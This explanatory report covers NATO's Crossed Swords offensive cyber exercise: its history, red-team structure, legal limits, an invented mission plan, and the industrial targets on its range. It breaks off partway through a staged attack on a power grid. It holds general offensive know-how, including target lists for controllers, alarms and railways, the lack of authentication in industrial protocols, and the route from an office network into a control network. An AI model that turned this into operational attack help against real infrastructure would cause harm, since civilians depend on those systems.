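# Crossed Swords: NATO's range-based training of offensive cyber teams and its use for testing AI agents

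## What is Crossed Swords, and why does NATO's cyber centre train attackers?

Crossed Swords is a yearly exercise in which specialists from NATO countries and their partners practise breaking into a fictional enemy's computer networks, which the organisers build for the exercise. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, Estonia, runs it, and for much of its history has done so with CERT.LV, the Latvian institution that responds to computer security incidents. Crossed Swords trains attackers, whereas most cyber exercises train defenders and include attackers so that the defenders have someone to practise against.

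### The range, the teams and the task

The enemy's networks sit on a cyber range, an isolated set of virtual machines and physical devices that imitates real networks so that people can practise attacks. (A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software; one server can host many.) In *Crossed Swords*, Blumbergs, Ottis and Vaarandi describe a range of about 200 virtual machines around the time of the 2019 edition, which made up a simulated internet, a segment for the attackers and a set of target networks. Software cannot imitate everything, so the organisers also connect real devices to the range. Some of these belong to industrial control systems (ICS), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as power grids, railways or doors.

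The teams are named by colour, as is usual in the field. The red team attacks and, in the published design, is by far the largest group, with around fifty experts. A blue team usually defends, but here it consists of up to four people who play the adversary and the adversary's ordinary users, who might open a malicious attachment. The white team, of one or two people, steers the scenario. The green team builds and runs the range, and the yellow team monitors the attacks and tells the red team what an opponent could see of them. The red team therefore faces only a few role-players, whereas a real adversary might have a fully staffed security operation.

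The red team practises a complete intrusion, from first access through movement inside the network to the final objective. In the second edition of 2020, according to CCDCOE's *Cyber defence training continues as exercise Crossed Swords is executed remotely* (2020), the teams acted on the orders of a military cyber command. They first had to identify and rank the enemy's targets and the ways into them, then establish a lasting presence in the enemy's systems, and finally cause as much disruption there as they could.

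### A centre that NATO accredits but does not command

According to CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*, member nations staff and fund the centre, and it is not an operational unit of the NATO Command Structure, the chain of military headquarters through which the alliance acts. Estonia proposed the centre in 2004, the year it joined NATO. Politically motivated cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 made other governments take the idea more seriously, and in May 2008 Estonia founded the centre with Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Spain. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, accredited it that October.

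NATO members join as sponsoring nations, each with one vote on the steering committee, and like-minded countries outside the alliance can join as contributing participants. Membership had reached 39 by 2026. The centre is more closely tied to NATO in training than its formal status implies, because since January 2018 it has been responsible for identifying and coordinating cyber defence education and training for all NATO bodies.

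The distinction matters because NATO has no hackers of its own. In a factsheet on cyber defence, NATO (2019) stated that it "has no plans to develop its own offensive cyber capabilities". Instead, allies "can volunteer their sovereign cyber effects" for NATO operations. An effect here is the result of an operation, such as a server that stops working. The ally delivers this result but keeps the tool that produced it. NATO compares this to tanks, ships and aircraft, which also remain national property when they serve under the alliance.

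The arrangement is called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies, or SCEPVA. A NATO commander asks for an effect and an ally may supply it, case by case, while keeping full national control over how it plans and carries out the operation, according to *Shortread on Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies* from C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre for command and control. Major General Wolfgang Renner, a German air force officer speaking for NATO's then new Cyber Operations Centre, told reporters that the alliance would integrate what willing allies offered but would not perform offensive operations itself, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO To 'Integrate' Offensive Cyber By Members* (2018). By then the United Kingdom, Denmark, the Netherlands and Estonia had made such offers and the United States had just done the same, according to the German Marshall Fund's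 *Offense as the New Defense*.

Operators who train at Crossed Swords in Tallinn return to their national units, and their governments decide whether they ever attack anything, for NATO or otherwise. The division between NATO's role and the national one has since become a little less clear. Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025) reports that two cyber headquarters took part in the 2025 edition, each acting for a fictional nation, and that NATO's own Cyber Operations Centre and Cyber Security Centre led one of them. This is compatible with the role Renner described, since somebody has to integrate the effects, but it means that NATO staff now rehearse managing offensive operations.

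### From workshop to joint operation

Blumbergs and colleagues date the exercise from 2014, when it was a purely technical workshop for people who attack networks. It then added other specialists, one group at a time. The centre announced in Defense Daily's *European Cyber Center Conducts Exercise With First Cyber-Kinetic Engagement* (2017) that the 2017 edition had the first "cyber-kinetic" engagement, meaning one that combined cyber operations with physical action. Special forces worked beside penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Federal Times reported that participants had to retrieve electronic equipment and storage devices as part of a mission to regain control of a military system. The scenario involved responsive cyber defence, which means entering an attacker's systems to stop an attack under way.

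The 2018 edition, in Latvia, kept that combination. Its training objectives were to attribute attacks, launch stealthy counterattacks and coordinate cyber units with kinetic ones (Cebul, 2018). The 2019 edition added a cyber command element and unmanned ground vehicles as targets, according to *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise* (Cowan, 2019). In Riga in 2020, six nations staffed the command element together for the first time (CERT.LV, *Exercise Crossed Swords Reached New Levels of Multinational and Interdisciplinary Cooperation*). Travel restrictions forced the second edition of 2020 online.

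By 2023 the stated objective of Crossed Swords was a complete sequence of cyberattacks, including digital forensics, according to *Exercise Crossed Swords Tests Allied Cyber Operations* (2023) by NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters responsible for developing the alliance's future forces. In 2025 private companies joined the military planning. The security firm mnemonic worked in a new task force for critical infrastructure, where it helped commanders understand and plan operations inside privately owned networks. The 2025 edition also introduced AI in a small planning experiment, and in 2026 participants built and evaluated AI agents, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). That edition ran in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, and *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) gives its size.

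| Edition | People | Countries | Size of the range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80 | 15 | no figure | Cebul |
| January 2019 | more than 100 | 21 | about 200 virtual machines | Cowan; Blumbergs and colleagues |
| January 2020 | more than 120 | 26 | no figure | CERT.LV |
| Second edition of 2020 (remote) | 74, or nearly 120 | 20 | more than 300 virtual machines | CCDCOE |
| December 2023 | no figure | more than 20 | 400 systems | NATO Allied Command Transformation |
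| November 2025 | 240 | around 40 | no figure | Estonian World |
| November 2026 | more than 250 | more than 40 | no figure | Teige |

The two head counts for the remote edition come from the same announcement and probably cover different groups: 74 counts the technical attackers and members of cyber commands, while the higher figure also includes military police and special operators. For 2025, Hoover (2025), in *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners*, also gives 240 people but about 45 countries. Dall and Hladky (2025), the exercise's director and deputy director, give 40 nations in *Exercise Crossed Swords*, and they were in a better position to know. The 2026 head count comes only from Teige's newsletter, although a CCDCOE notice confirms that the exercise was under way on 2 November.

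Sources also disagree on the number of editions. Biermann (2019), in the US Air Force article *AFCYBER teams with allied partners for XS19*, calls the 2019 exercise the third annual one, which would put the first in 2017. The organisers counted January 2020 as the sixth. Their count looks more reliable, because Biermann also describes the CCDCOE as a civilian organisation, when it has had the status of an international military organisation since 2008. But at one edition a year, their count implies a first edition in 2015, which doesn't quite fit a start in 2014. Either the exercise skipped a year or the organisers leave out the original workshop.

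Attendance tripled between 2018 and 2025, but much of the growth seems to have come from command staff and other specialists, so the number of hackers training there may not have tripled. Carry Kangur, the centre's head of cyber exercises, said the training audience was already split evenly between technical teams and the cyber command in the remote edition.

### The tie to Locked Shields

The CCDCOE also runs a much larger yearly exercise, Locked Shields, which has trained defenders since 2010. In 2024 it brought together 4,000 experts from more than 40 nations. Eighteen blue teams defended around 6,000 virtual systems against more than 8,000 attacks, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence* (2024). The 2026 edition had more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). That is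 about sixteen times as many participants as Crossed Swords has.

Crossed Swords prepared the people who launch those 8,000 attacks. Cowan reported in 2019 that the exercise took place ahead of Locked Shields and aimed to train the specialists who would form Locked Shields' red team. CERT.LV wrote in January 2020 that many of the participants in Riga would join the red team at the upcoming Locked Shields. The timing suited this purpose, since the editions from 2017 to early 2020 with known dates took place in January or February, and Locked Shields takes place in spring.

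Crossed Swords has since moved to after Locked Shields in the calendar year. It took place in December in 2023 and 2024, and in November in 2025 and 2026. NATO Allied Command Transformation wrote in 2023 that Crossed Swords "picks up where Locked Shields left off" and that it "also" helps prepare the Locked Shields red team. Dall and Hladky describe the two exercises, and a third called APEX, as synchronised for continuity.

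A red team in Locked Shields is a training aid. It succeeds if the defenders learn from it, and it doesn't need a war aim. A red team running an operation has to choose among targets, stay hidden, and give a commander something useful. Crossed Swords could have remained a workshop if it only had to supply attackers for Locked Shields. The command element, special forces and lawyers make sense if the aim is to learn how to run an operation.

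### Why train attackers at all?

In the older, defensive justification, Blumbergs and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders must both train if defensive methods are to develop, especially where the two depend on each other in real operations. Even a country that never intended to attack anyone could accept this argument. Blumbergs and colleagues observe that most exercises cast the attackers as role-players, and that exercises meant to improve the attackers are rare or absent from the public record. A range also lets participants practise attacks that their employers would forbid. For example, some have the same kind of industrial controllers in their own organisations but may not attack them because they are in use. Developers and participants report that they learned a good deal from the training, but Blumbergs and colleagues left the study of how much people learn and retain to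 future work.

The newer justification is that states need to be able to attack. Lauri Luht, who managed the centre's technical exercises, gave a milder version in 2019, when he spoke of combating threats "also by using the offensive tactics, if necessary", in a report by the network security company GreyCortex (2019). The centre's director, Tõnis Saar, was blunter at the opening of the 2025 edition. He said that complex operations and hybrid tactics, meaning hostile acts that stop short of open war, had become the norm, and that "in cyberspace, we need to adopt a wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities". The centre's description of the exercise has also varied. It announced the 2024 edition as an "offensive cyber operations exercise". The directors called it a "comprehensive cyber defence exercise" early in their slides for 2025 and closed with the motto "Sharpen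 in Peace, Strike in Conflict".

Saar's published statement describes a threat but does not explain why offence would reduce it. Emily Otto, a former military cyber operator, gives a reason in *Counterpunch*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis. She argues that cyberspace is a place of constant contact, where attacks stay below the threshold of war, attribution is unclear and attackers rarely face consequences. In her view, deterrence therefore fails, and defenders who wait give up the initiative. Offensive operations could take down the servers from which criminals and hostile states run their intrusions. She says only a few allies, such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, conduct such operations, and the others free-ride. Some of this thinking has reached NATO's leadership. In December 2025 Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee,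 said the alliance was weighing a more assertive response to Russian cyber operations and sabotage, according to the Kyiv Independent's *NATO may get 'more aggressive' in countering Russia's hybrid attacks*.

Critics have mostly addressed NATO's offensive turn in general and said little about Crossed Swords or Saar's remarks, but one objection does apply to the exercise. Defence24's *Proactive NATO* points out that cyber operations remain embedded in intelligence services, whose secrecy makes it harder to share information about capabilities and intentions, and that allies differ greatly in what they can do. If so, no government is likely to bring its best tools to an unclassified exercise with forty nations taking part. Participants can learn method and coordination together, which is useful but falls short of the "strong offensive cyber capabilities" that Saar called for.

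Another difficulty is that Otto herself considers the aversion to offensive operations political rather than technical, since many allies regard them as legally or ethically off limits. Training more operators would not change that. She also doesn't address the risk of escalation or of damage to the networks of uninvolved countries, so her case offers little to reassure a government that hesitates for those reasons.

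## How are the attacking team and its mission designed?

The fullest public description of the design is a 2019 paper by Blumbergs and colleagues, which covers the January 2019 edition. *Specialized Cyber Red Team Responsive Computer Network Operations*, Blumbergs's 2019 doctoral thesis, adds detail about hints, decoys and the law. Blumbergs created the exercise and directed its technical side, so both works are good evidence of what the organisers intended but weaker evidence of how well it worked. The best-documented changes since then are to the command level above the hackers, which grew from a small group into a military headquarters and later into two.

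### Training objectives

The 2019 edition took three consecutive days, which stood for a fast operation of 24 hours. The organisers set the red team six training objectives:

1. Find out how far an intruder has compromised the systems of the team's own side, gather evidence for technical attribution (working out which systems and which actor an attack came from), and stop the attack.
2. Enter the adversary's systems in a responsive cyber defence operation.
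3. Attack stealthily, and learn which techniques suit a fast covert operation.
4. Work as one team towards the mission's objectives.
5. Develop the technical and personal skills needed to manage an operation, pass information around and take over target systems.
6. Explore how the cyber and physical parts of an operation depend on each other.

Besides breaking into systems, the red team does forensic work that defenders usually do, because it has to know who attacked before it can respond. The objectives also cover teamwork and joint work with soldiers, and a technically excellent team could still fail those.

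The mission has its own objectives, which come from that year's story. The organisers accept that a mission may fail, as real missions sometimes do. By 2019, the red team had completed every mission objective in only one edition.

### The chain of command

No country had publicly described how it commands a combined cyber and physical operation, according to Blumbergs and colleagues, so the organisers treated the command structure as an experiment.

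A cyber commander leads the operation. The commander is a trainee too, and decides which effects the operation needs and coordinates the sub-teams at a high level. Below the commander is a leader group of three: the red team leader, an intelligence officer, and an operational security officer, who tries to keep the adversary from learning who the attackers are and what they are doing. The group turns the commander's wishes into tasks for five specialist sub-teams:

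- **Client-side attack** gets the first foothold through the people who use the target's computers, then makes sure the team keeps its access.
- **Network attack and exploit development** maps the target's networks, takes over exposed services, and attacks specialised systems such as radio networks and industrial controllers.
- **Web application attack** goes after websites and the databases behind them, for the information they hold and as a way into the internal network.
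- **Digital battlefield forensics** recovers data from phones, computers and storage devices that the other sub-teams obtain.
- **Kinetic forces**, who are soldiers and law-enforcement officers, carry out surveillance, enter buildings, seize hardware and capture people.

Over several editions, the organisers found that sub-teams of 6 to 10 experts best balanced capability and ease of management. They based this on experience and published no comparison of different sizes. Five such sub-teams would have 30 to 50 people in total, so a red team of around fifty implies that most were near the upper limit.

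The organisers divided the team by speciality, rather than having one group gain access and another cause the final damage, so that everyone has work throughout the exercise. The drawback is that the sub-teams constantly have to hand things over. The web sub-team may find a password that only the network sub-team can use, and the forensics sub-team depends on hardware that soldiers bring back.

Arik (2026), in *The Planning, Development and Execution of Cyberspace Operations*, argues that a planner of offensive operations must be able to turn complex technical detail into something a mission commander can use, and explain the commander's needs to the technical teams. In the 2019 structure, this work falls mainly to the leader group, whose three members could easily become a bottleneck for the five sub-teams.

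Legal advisers work at every level of the chain and give their view of planned actions under international and domestic law.

### Hints and role-players

Each sub-team has a liaison from the white team who watches it and can give its leader small hints. Liaisons step in when a sub-team spends too long on the wrong target or strays far from the scenario. A strategic adviser, also from the white team, does the same for the commander. Blumbergs and colleagues say the white team usually has no more than two people. That figure probably counts only those who steer the scenario, since the five liaisons and the adviser already exceed it.

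An instructor supervises the trainees during the hardest technical tasks, such as developing an attack on an industrial controller. Blumbergs explains that the instructor gives hints as leading questions, so that trainees can understand the problem and still finish in a reasonable time.

This is sensible teaching, but it makes the results harder to interpret. A sub-team that takes over a controller after several leading questions has learned something, but it might not have managed alone. Blumbergs and colleagues don't report how many hints the red team received, so its record probably overstates its unaided ability by an unknown amount.

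The blue team also influences how far the attackers get. Its members have red-team experience and act under the white team's direct control. When the client-side sub-team sends a malicious message to a fictional employee, the blue-team member playing that employee judges the quality of the attempt and the sophistication of its delivery, then allows or denies the foothold.

An expert's verdict is a better test than a simulated user who opens everything, but the expert is an imperfect stand-in for a real employee, who doesn't know that an attack is coming and may be busier or more careless. The organisers also have a reason to be lenient, because a red team that cannot get in on the first day has little to do on the second. Blumbergs and colleagues write that the blue team is there partly to manage the attackers' progress.

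The blue team can also hit back, so the red team has to protect itself. According to Blumbergs, the blue team mostly exploits the attackers' carelessness, such as default passwords on their machines, identifying data in the files they send, or access points they have left unattended.

### Writing a scenario for attackers

The organisers write the technical scenario first, starting from the developers' ideas about what they would like people to attack. The exercise is small enough to try out new and unusual technology. The scenario sets out the ways into each system, what depends on what, and any alternative paths.

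The political story comes second. From it, the players learn what has happened, why their country is responding, what they should achieve, and their rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how they may act. It is set on a group of fictional islands. Berylia is a small NATO member with a modest army and an electronics industry. Crimsonia is the largest island, rich in resources, heavily armed and increasingly aggressive. Revalia is small and neutral. The players form a Berylian rapid response team. The conflict has escalated from one edition to the next, with Crimsonia attacking Berylia's critical networks, misusing a neutral country's infrastructure, planting double agents, imposing blockades and finally invading.

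Because the developers prepare the attacks first, the story has to justify them. A military planner would normally start from a political aim and look for targets that serve it. The exercise's method produces varied and interesting targets, but it may give commanders less practice in asking whether a target is worth attacking.

A later story, used in the 2022 edition, had a clearer military aim. Berylia wanted to keep the Crimsonian navy in port so that its own fleet had time to protect important locations, according to Splunk, a software company that helped the yellow team. The attackers ran four operations, against Crimsonia's defence ministry, president's office, news service and foreign ministry. In each they had to gain a foothold, steal and report intelligence, plant false information, and destroy systems when ordered.

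All four operations had the same vague goal of stopping the institution "from performing effectively", and a commander would struggle to tell when the team had achieved it. *Planning Cyberspace Operations*, a study of the 2021 edition by Arik, Venables and Ottis, recommends a measurable goal: reduce the availability of a named target by 50%, from one stated time to another. Splunk's summary may have simplified the real orders, but it gives no way to rank the news service against the defence ministry, even though only the ministry has an obvious connection to ships.

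The developers design nearly all the challenges in the technical scenario to require more than one sub-team. They also include more work than the players can finish in the time available, so the commander has to decide what to leave undone. The white team accepts and sometimes encourages unplanned approaches, as long as the players can still reach the mission's objectives.

The developers also add decoys, including honeypots, systems that exist only to attract intruders and record what they do. Blumbergs writes that decoys teach players to recognise a trap and show them that they need not attack every system they find. The liaisons weaken this lesson somewhat, since one of their tasks is to stop a sub-team from wasting too much time on a decoy.

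### How a scenario for defenders differs

The defending teams in Locked Shields have to protect their systems, report incidents, make strategic decisions and solve forensic, legal and media tasks, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defense exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2023). Scenario designers begin with what the defenders must keep running. For 2026 they added an election system because of the need to protect democratic integrity, exercise director Dan Ungureanu said in CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026).

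AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes an exercise in which a single red team launched simulated attacks while 16 blue teams detected them and restored damaged systems. To compare the blue teams fairly, the organisers have to expose each one to roughly the same attacks at roughly the same time. They therefore script the attacks in advance instead of letting the red team improvise. If an attack fails because an attacker made a mistake, the organisers have to fix the problem, and they learn nothing from it about the defenders.

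At Crossed Swords, the same mistake counts as a result of the exercise, because the attackers' choices determine how far they get and the white team lets them fail. But only a few role-players defend, so success is weak evidence that the red team could beat a determined and fully staffed defence.

### Legal limits

The organisers take the legal limits from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study in which international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. The manual is influential but does not bind states. Blumbergs was the lawyers' technical adviser.

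International law allows a state to respond to another state's unlawful act with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful themselves. Blumbergs notes that private companies and non-governmental organisations can never take countermeasures in the legal sense. In the story, the Berylian government therefore assembles the players and places them under military supervision.

The response must also be necessary and proportionate. Crimsonia's attack must be under way or imminent, and the red team may not do more than the threat justifies. The players must verify their targets, take constant care, and keep the effects within the systems and places they intend to hit. They often don't know where a machine physically is, and in those cases they try to confine the attack to the target's range of network addresses.

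Third parties cause the most practical trouble. Crimsonia may attack through rented servers or hijacked public websites whose owners have nothing to do with the conflict, and pursuing the attackers can mean entering those systems. The lawyers have to assess how this would affect the owners. If the server is in neutral Revalia, the commander may have to choose another path or collect more evidence of who is behind the attack before the team enters it. In some missions the team might also pose as another attacker, but Blumbergs considers it unclear whether the law permits this.

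The lawyers work mostly through discussion. The organisers introduce legal problems during the exercise, and the players consider them when they meet to review the situation. Blumbergs says that legal aspects are not among the primary objectives. Arik and colleagues found that in 2021 the legal advisers asked for a larger part in planning. Earlier involvement would give them more chance to improve a plan instead of only objecting to it once it is finished.

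The organisers also settle the largest legal question in advance by making Crimsonia's actions serious enough to count as an armed attack, the threshold at which international law permits self-defence. Blumbergs explains that with a milder story, the players would struggle to prove that they needed to enter Crimsonia's networks, and the exercise would suffer. The players therefore practise deciding how to attack but get little practice in deciding whether to attack, a decision that many allied governments hesitate over.

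Blumbergs writes that the exercise's story generally avoids armed conflict, but one edition included a military invasion.

### An invented mission

In an invented example that combines these elements, Crimsonia has attacked Berylia's power grid, and its fleet will refuel between hours 20 and 24 of the operation, then sail. Berylia's commander wants the naval base's fuel pumps idle for those four hours. The mission has ten milestones, which are steps whose completion somebody can check.

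| No. | Milestone | Who does the work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence ties the attack on Berylia to the Crimsonian fleet | Forensics | 2 |
| 2 | The commander approves the operation after legal advice | Command, lawyers | 1 |
| 3 | Foothold on a workstation at the naval base | Client-side | 4 |
| 4 | Access to the base's internal servers | Network | 5 |
| 5 | Evidence that the fleet relies on a contractor's server in Revalia, and legal approval to enter it | Forensics, lawyers | 3 |
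| 6 | Access to the contractor's server | Web | 3 |
| 7 | Soldiers bring back a laptop from the fuel depot | Kinetic | 4 |
| 8 | Plans of the depot recovered from the laptop | Forensics | 2 |
| 9 | Access to the depot's control network | Network | 3 |
| 10 | Control of the pumps, ready for the order at hour 20 | Network | 4 |

Each arrow below runs from a milestone to one that depends on it. The team can reach the control network (9) through the base's offices (3 and 4) or through the contractor (5 and 6), but it needs the depot's plans (8) either way.

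```
            +--> 3 --> 4 --+
            |              +-- either --> 9 --+
1 --> 2 ----+--> 5 --> 6 --+                  +-- both --> 10
            |                                 |
            +--> 7 --> 8 ---------------------+
```

If everything goes well, the team controls the pumps at hour 16 through the contractor or at hour 19 through the offices. Both are early enough, but someone outside the team can block either route. Suppose the commander tries only the contractor, and at hour 6 the lawyers refuse permission to enter a server in a neutral country. If the client-side sub-team starts on the offices only then, the team finishes at hour 22, and the fleet has half its fuel. If the commander instead tries only the offices and the blue team rejects the first attempt at a foothold, a second attempt of the same length delays the finish to hour 23.

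The commander should therefore start both routes at hour 3. This barely slows either route at first, because different sub-teams do the work. But two intrusions give Crimsonia two chances to notice something is wrong.

A harder choice comes at hour 7, when the lawyers have approved the contractor route and the client-side sub-team has just gained a foothold in the offices. The network sub-team could use the foothold immediately to break into the internal servers, but that would occupy it until hour 12, and the web sub-team expects to open the faster contractor route at hour 9. If the network sub-team goes for the servers, the mission is ready at hour 19 and the contractor route saves no time. The network sub-team does better to wait two hours for the contractor route and keep the foothold in reserve.

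The forensics sub-team also has to set priorities. Every hour it loses on the evidence about Revalia delays the contractor route by an hour. The depot's plans are less urgent because the sub-team can have them at hour 9 and nobody can use them before hour 12. If the sub-team falls behind, it should leave the laptop until later.

The team should also avoid some actions entirely. The base's security cameras and radio network are tempting targets, but no milestone depends on them. A decoy that looks like part of the depot could delay the network sub-team by three hours. The mission would survive that delay on the contractor route, where it would be ready at hour 19, but on the office route it would not be ready until hour 22. Cutting power to the whole harbour might be easier than reaching the pumps, but it would affect civilians, and the lawyers would have to consider whether it was proportionate.

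In an exercise, the red team would have to work out these dependencies without the graph, using what it found and some help from a liaison. The liaison might ask, for example, which outside firms have access to the depot. If the team discovered a third way to the pumps, it could use it.

### From a command group to two headquarters

The aim is still to practise a whole intrusion, and CCDCOE again announced this as the focus of the 2024 edition. But the command level grew from a commander and a leader group of three in 2019 to a cyber headquarters with a staff of 23 by December 2021.

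The new headquarters had a difficult start. Arik and colleagues surveyed 19 of its 23 staff on the last day. About two-thirds felt that their roles did not match their abilities, fewer than half understood the environment they were operating in, and the headquarters' mission was unclear to them. These are self-assessments from one small group in one year, but an interview with the headquarters' commander, Uko Valtenberg, supports them. The headquarters was supposed to direct the whole operation but also had some tactical elements. Some roles, including cyber intelligence, did not exist. The staff also did not join until the second phase of the operation, shortly before planning for the attack began, so they missed the earlier work to understand the adversary.

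According to the study, such a headquarters needs a mandate to operate in the adversary's territory, rules of engagement, a statement of the higher commander's intent, and a prioritized list of targets. Without these, the staff in the invented mission would not know whether the pumps mattered more than the radio network.

One respondent in 2021 suggested having several headquarters, which could produce different plans and results. Estonian World reported that the 2025 edition had two, NATO's and one led by Estonia's Cyber Command. It is unclear from public accounts whether the fictional nations they represented were allies or enemies, but the organisers said they aimed to reflect decisions across allied and partner nations, which suggests allies. If so, the second headquarters added a coordination problem but did not give the red team a stronger opponent.

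The objectives for 2025 reflect the change. Most of the 2019 objectives described what a red team should be able to do, but of the 2025 objectives Hoover lists, only tactical cyber operations clearly does so. The others are strategic command and control, integration with other military domains, a test of partnership between public and private organisations, and the validation of technology. Defenders also took part, since Dall and Hladky mention threat hunters, who search networks for undetected intruders, but their slides do not show whether these hunters pursued the exercise's own attackers.

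The directors also divided the offensive units into those under command and "volunteers", and tested frameworks for cyber volunteers. They used the label "IT-Army", the name of the volunteer hackers Ukraine's government called on after Russia's 2022 invasion. The 2019 design assumed that the government assembled all the attackers and the military supervised them, which does not hold for volunteers. A commander cannot order volunteers to wait or to leave a neutral country's server alone, because they are outside the chain of command. If volunteers in the invented mission tried to help by knocking the contractor's server offline at hour 8, they would close the faster route.

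The 2025 exercise also added a digital emblem from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which marks protected computer systems as a red cross marks a hospital. Attackers must recognise the emblem and leave those systems alone. This is a more realistic reason for restraint than a decoy, because real networks can include hospital systems.

The private companies that joined the planning in 2025 raise a separate legal question, because companies may not take countermeasures. mnemonic describes its part as support for the decision-makers. This seems compatible with the rule as long as companies advise and the state acts. That separation would be harder to maintain if a company's staff had to operate the systems involved, as they often would in a power grid or a telephone network.

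## What do the attackers have to break into, and how realistic are the industrial systems?

Most of the range consists of simulated office computers and servers, but a few special targets, such as a bunker door and a power grid, run at least partly on real equipment.

### The game network

Blumbergs and colleagues (2019) describe about 200 virtual machines, including Windows and Linux workstations arranged like those of a normal office or business. The attackers can reach these networks through a simulated internet, which also lets the scenario include hijacked websites and neutral servers without anyone touching real ones.

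The range has grown since then. NATO Allied Command Transformation counted 400 "systems" in 2023, but that figure may include physical devices, so the network may not have doubled in size.

No single target organisation can be large, because the 200 machines also had to supply the internet and the attackers' own computers. Locked Shields is far bigger in total. If its organisers divided the virtual systems evenly among the defending teams in 2024, each team had about 330, which is close to the size of the Crossed Swords range. Much of the difference between the two exercises would then come from Locked Shields running a separate copy of its network for each team.

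### Controllers, terminal units and protocols

The special targets include industrial equipment, which works differently from office computers. Uljāns and Blumbergs, in *Industrial and Automation Control System Cyber Range Prototype for Offensive Capability Development* (2022), built a small training range around a district heating plant. The range is not part of Crossed Swords, but the paper describes an industrial target in far more detail than any account of Crossed Swords.

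The plant centres on a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that runs machinery. It repeatedly reads sensors, compares the readings with the operator's settings, and adjusts valves or motors. In the heating plant, the operator sets a temperature, and the controller opens or closes the gas valve until the measured temperature matches it. If the temperature or pressure passes a limit, the controller shuts off the gas.

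A remote terminal unit does a similar job, typically at an unstaffed site such as an electrical substation. It sends measurements to a distant control centre and carries out the centre's commands, such as opening a circuit breaker. Operators monitor and control the equipment through supervisory software, which often runs on a Windows computer.

The devices communicate through industrial protocols, which fix the format and timing of each message. PROFINET connects controllers and machines within a plant and responds in microseconds. IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC-104) is commonly used to control power grids. Neither has built-in security, according to Blumbergs's *Remote Exploit Development for Cyber Red Team Computer Network Operations* (2019). A device generally carries out a correctly formed command without checking who sent it, so much of the difficulty for an attacker is in reaching the right network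 and understanding the industrial process.

### The published targets

Blumbergs and colleagues list ten special targets that the organisers had introduced by 2019. The list covers several editions, so the red team may not have faced all ten in any one edition.

| Target | Equipment | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Bunker door | Siemens controllers; door unspecified | The door moves at the attackers' command |
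| Alarm system | Paradox alarm for a protected building | The attackers learn the PIN code |
| Security camera | Network camera of an unnamed make | Full remote control of the camera |
| Power grid | Martem remote terminal unit; the grid behind it unspecified | Control over the power supply |
| Unmanned aircraft | Threod aircraft flying over protected territory | Control over steering and video |
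| Unmanned ground vehicles | Milrem vehicles, playing an enemy tank force | Full control of the vehicles |
| Ship navigation and tracking | The real maritime tracking protocol; hardware unspecified | Control of the ship, and false ships on the tracking display |
| Military radio | Harris military-grade data network | Access to the network through its encryption keys |
| Mobile base stations | Stations from the Latvian operator LMT | An enemy agent's text messages and location |
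| Railway control | Siemens controller; trains unspecified | A train stops or derails |

Blumbergs and colleagues name a manufacturer or supplier for eight of the ten targets, which suggests real equipment, but they don't label each target as real or simulated. GREYCORTEX (2019) confirms that the ground vehicles were real. The makers of the aircraft and the ground vehicles were partners of the 2019 exercise, so the choice of targets probably depends partly on which companies are willing to lend equipment.

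The base stations were connected to LMT's actual mobile network, so this part of the game was not fully isolated. The connection makes the target more realistic, but it also requires the organisers to protect real customers from the trainees' mistakes.

Attacks on six of the targets have a physical effect, making something move, stop or lose power. The alarm, the camera, the radio network and the base stations mainly provide information or access, much of it useful to the soldiers. For example, an alarm code helps them enter a building, and a phone's location helps them find its owner.

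Only the door, the power grid and the railway are industrial control systems in the usual sense. The door and the railway use the same Siemens model, the S7-1200, which cost about 700 euros when Uljāns and Blumbergs priced one for their own range. The industrial part of the published list therefore includes two families of device, and experience with them may not carry over to equipment from other makers.

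Later accounts are less specific. CCDCOE says the second exercise of 2020 included challenges involving industrial control systems, and the slides by Dall and Hladky list critical national infrastructure as a focus in 2025, but neither source names any equipment. The 2026 targets may be quite different from those in the table.

### Why attach real equipment?

Uljāns and Blumbergs explain that software alone is not enough because real devices respond to an attack with the same delays and communication patterns as in a working plant. Real devices also have flaws in their hardware and built-in software that are hard or impossible to reproduce in a virtual copy.

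A controller's security flaws matter most in an exercise for attackers. A simulated controller does what its programmer thought of, so trainees can find only weaknesses that somebody added, deliberately or by accident. A commercial controller may have weaknesses that nobody at the exercise knows about. Defenders mostly need to spot the signs of an attack and respond, so a good simulation may be enough for them.

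Real equipment has drawbacks too. It costs money and takes time to reconfigure. Some attacks can damage it permanently, whereas an organiser can restore a virtual machine from a saved copy in minutes.

A hybrid range uses real controllers and simulates the rest. The supervisory software, for example, can be virtualised with little loss of realism because it runs on an ordinary computer anyway. Of the 28 industrial ranges that Uljāns and Blumbergs reviewed, 15 were virtual, nine were physical and only four were hybrid. Crossed Swords uses the less common hybrid design, which probably suits its purpose well.

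### From the office to a power cut

No public account follows a Crossed Swords team through the power-grid target step by step. But the staged scenario of Uljāns and Blumbergs, together with what the organisers say about the target, gives a reasonable picture of the stages:

1. **Foothold.** The attackers gain control of a computer in the power company's office network. Uljāns and Blumbergs assume that this has already happened, whereas at Crossed Swords the red team has to achieve it.
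2. **Survey.** They find out what else is on the office network and which machines have a connection to the control network.
3. **Crossing.** They move from the office network to the control network. A firewall should separate the two, but Uljāns and Blumbergs deliberately left a way around theirs, because they believe that automation engineers sometimes neglect security practices.
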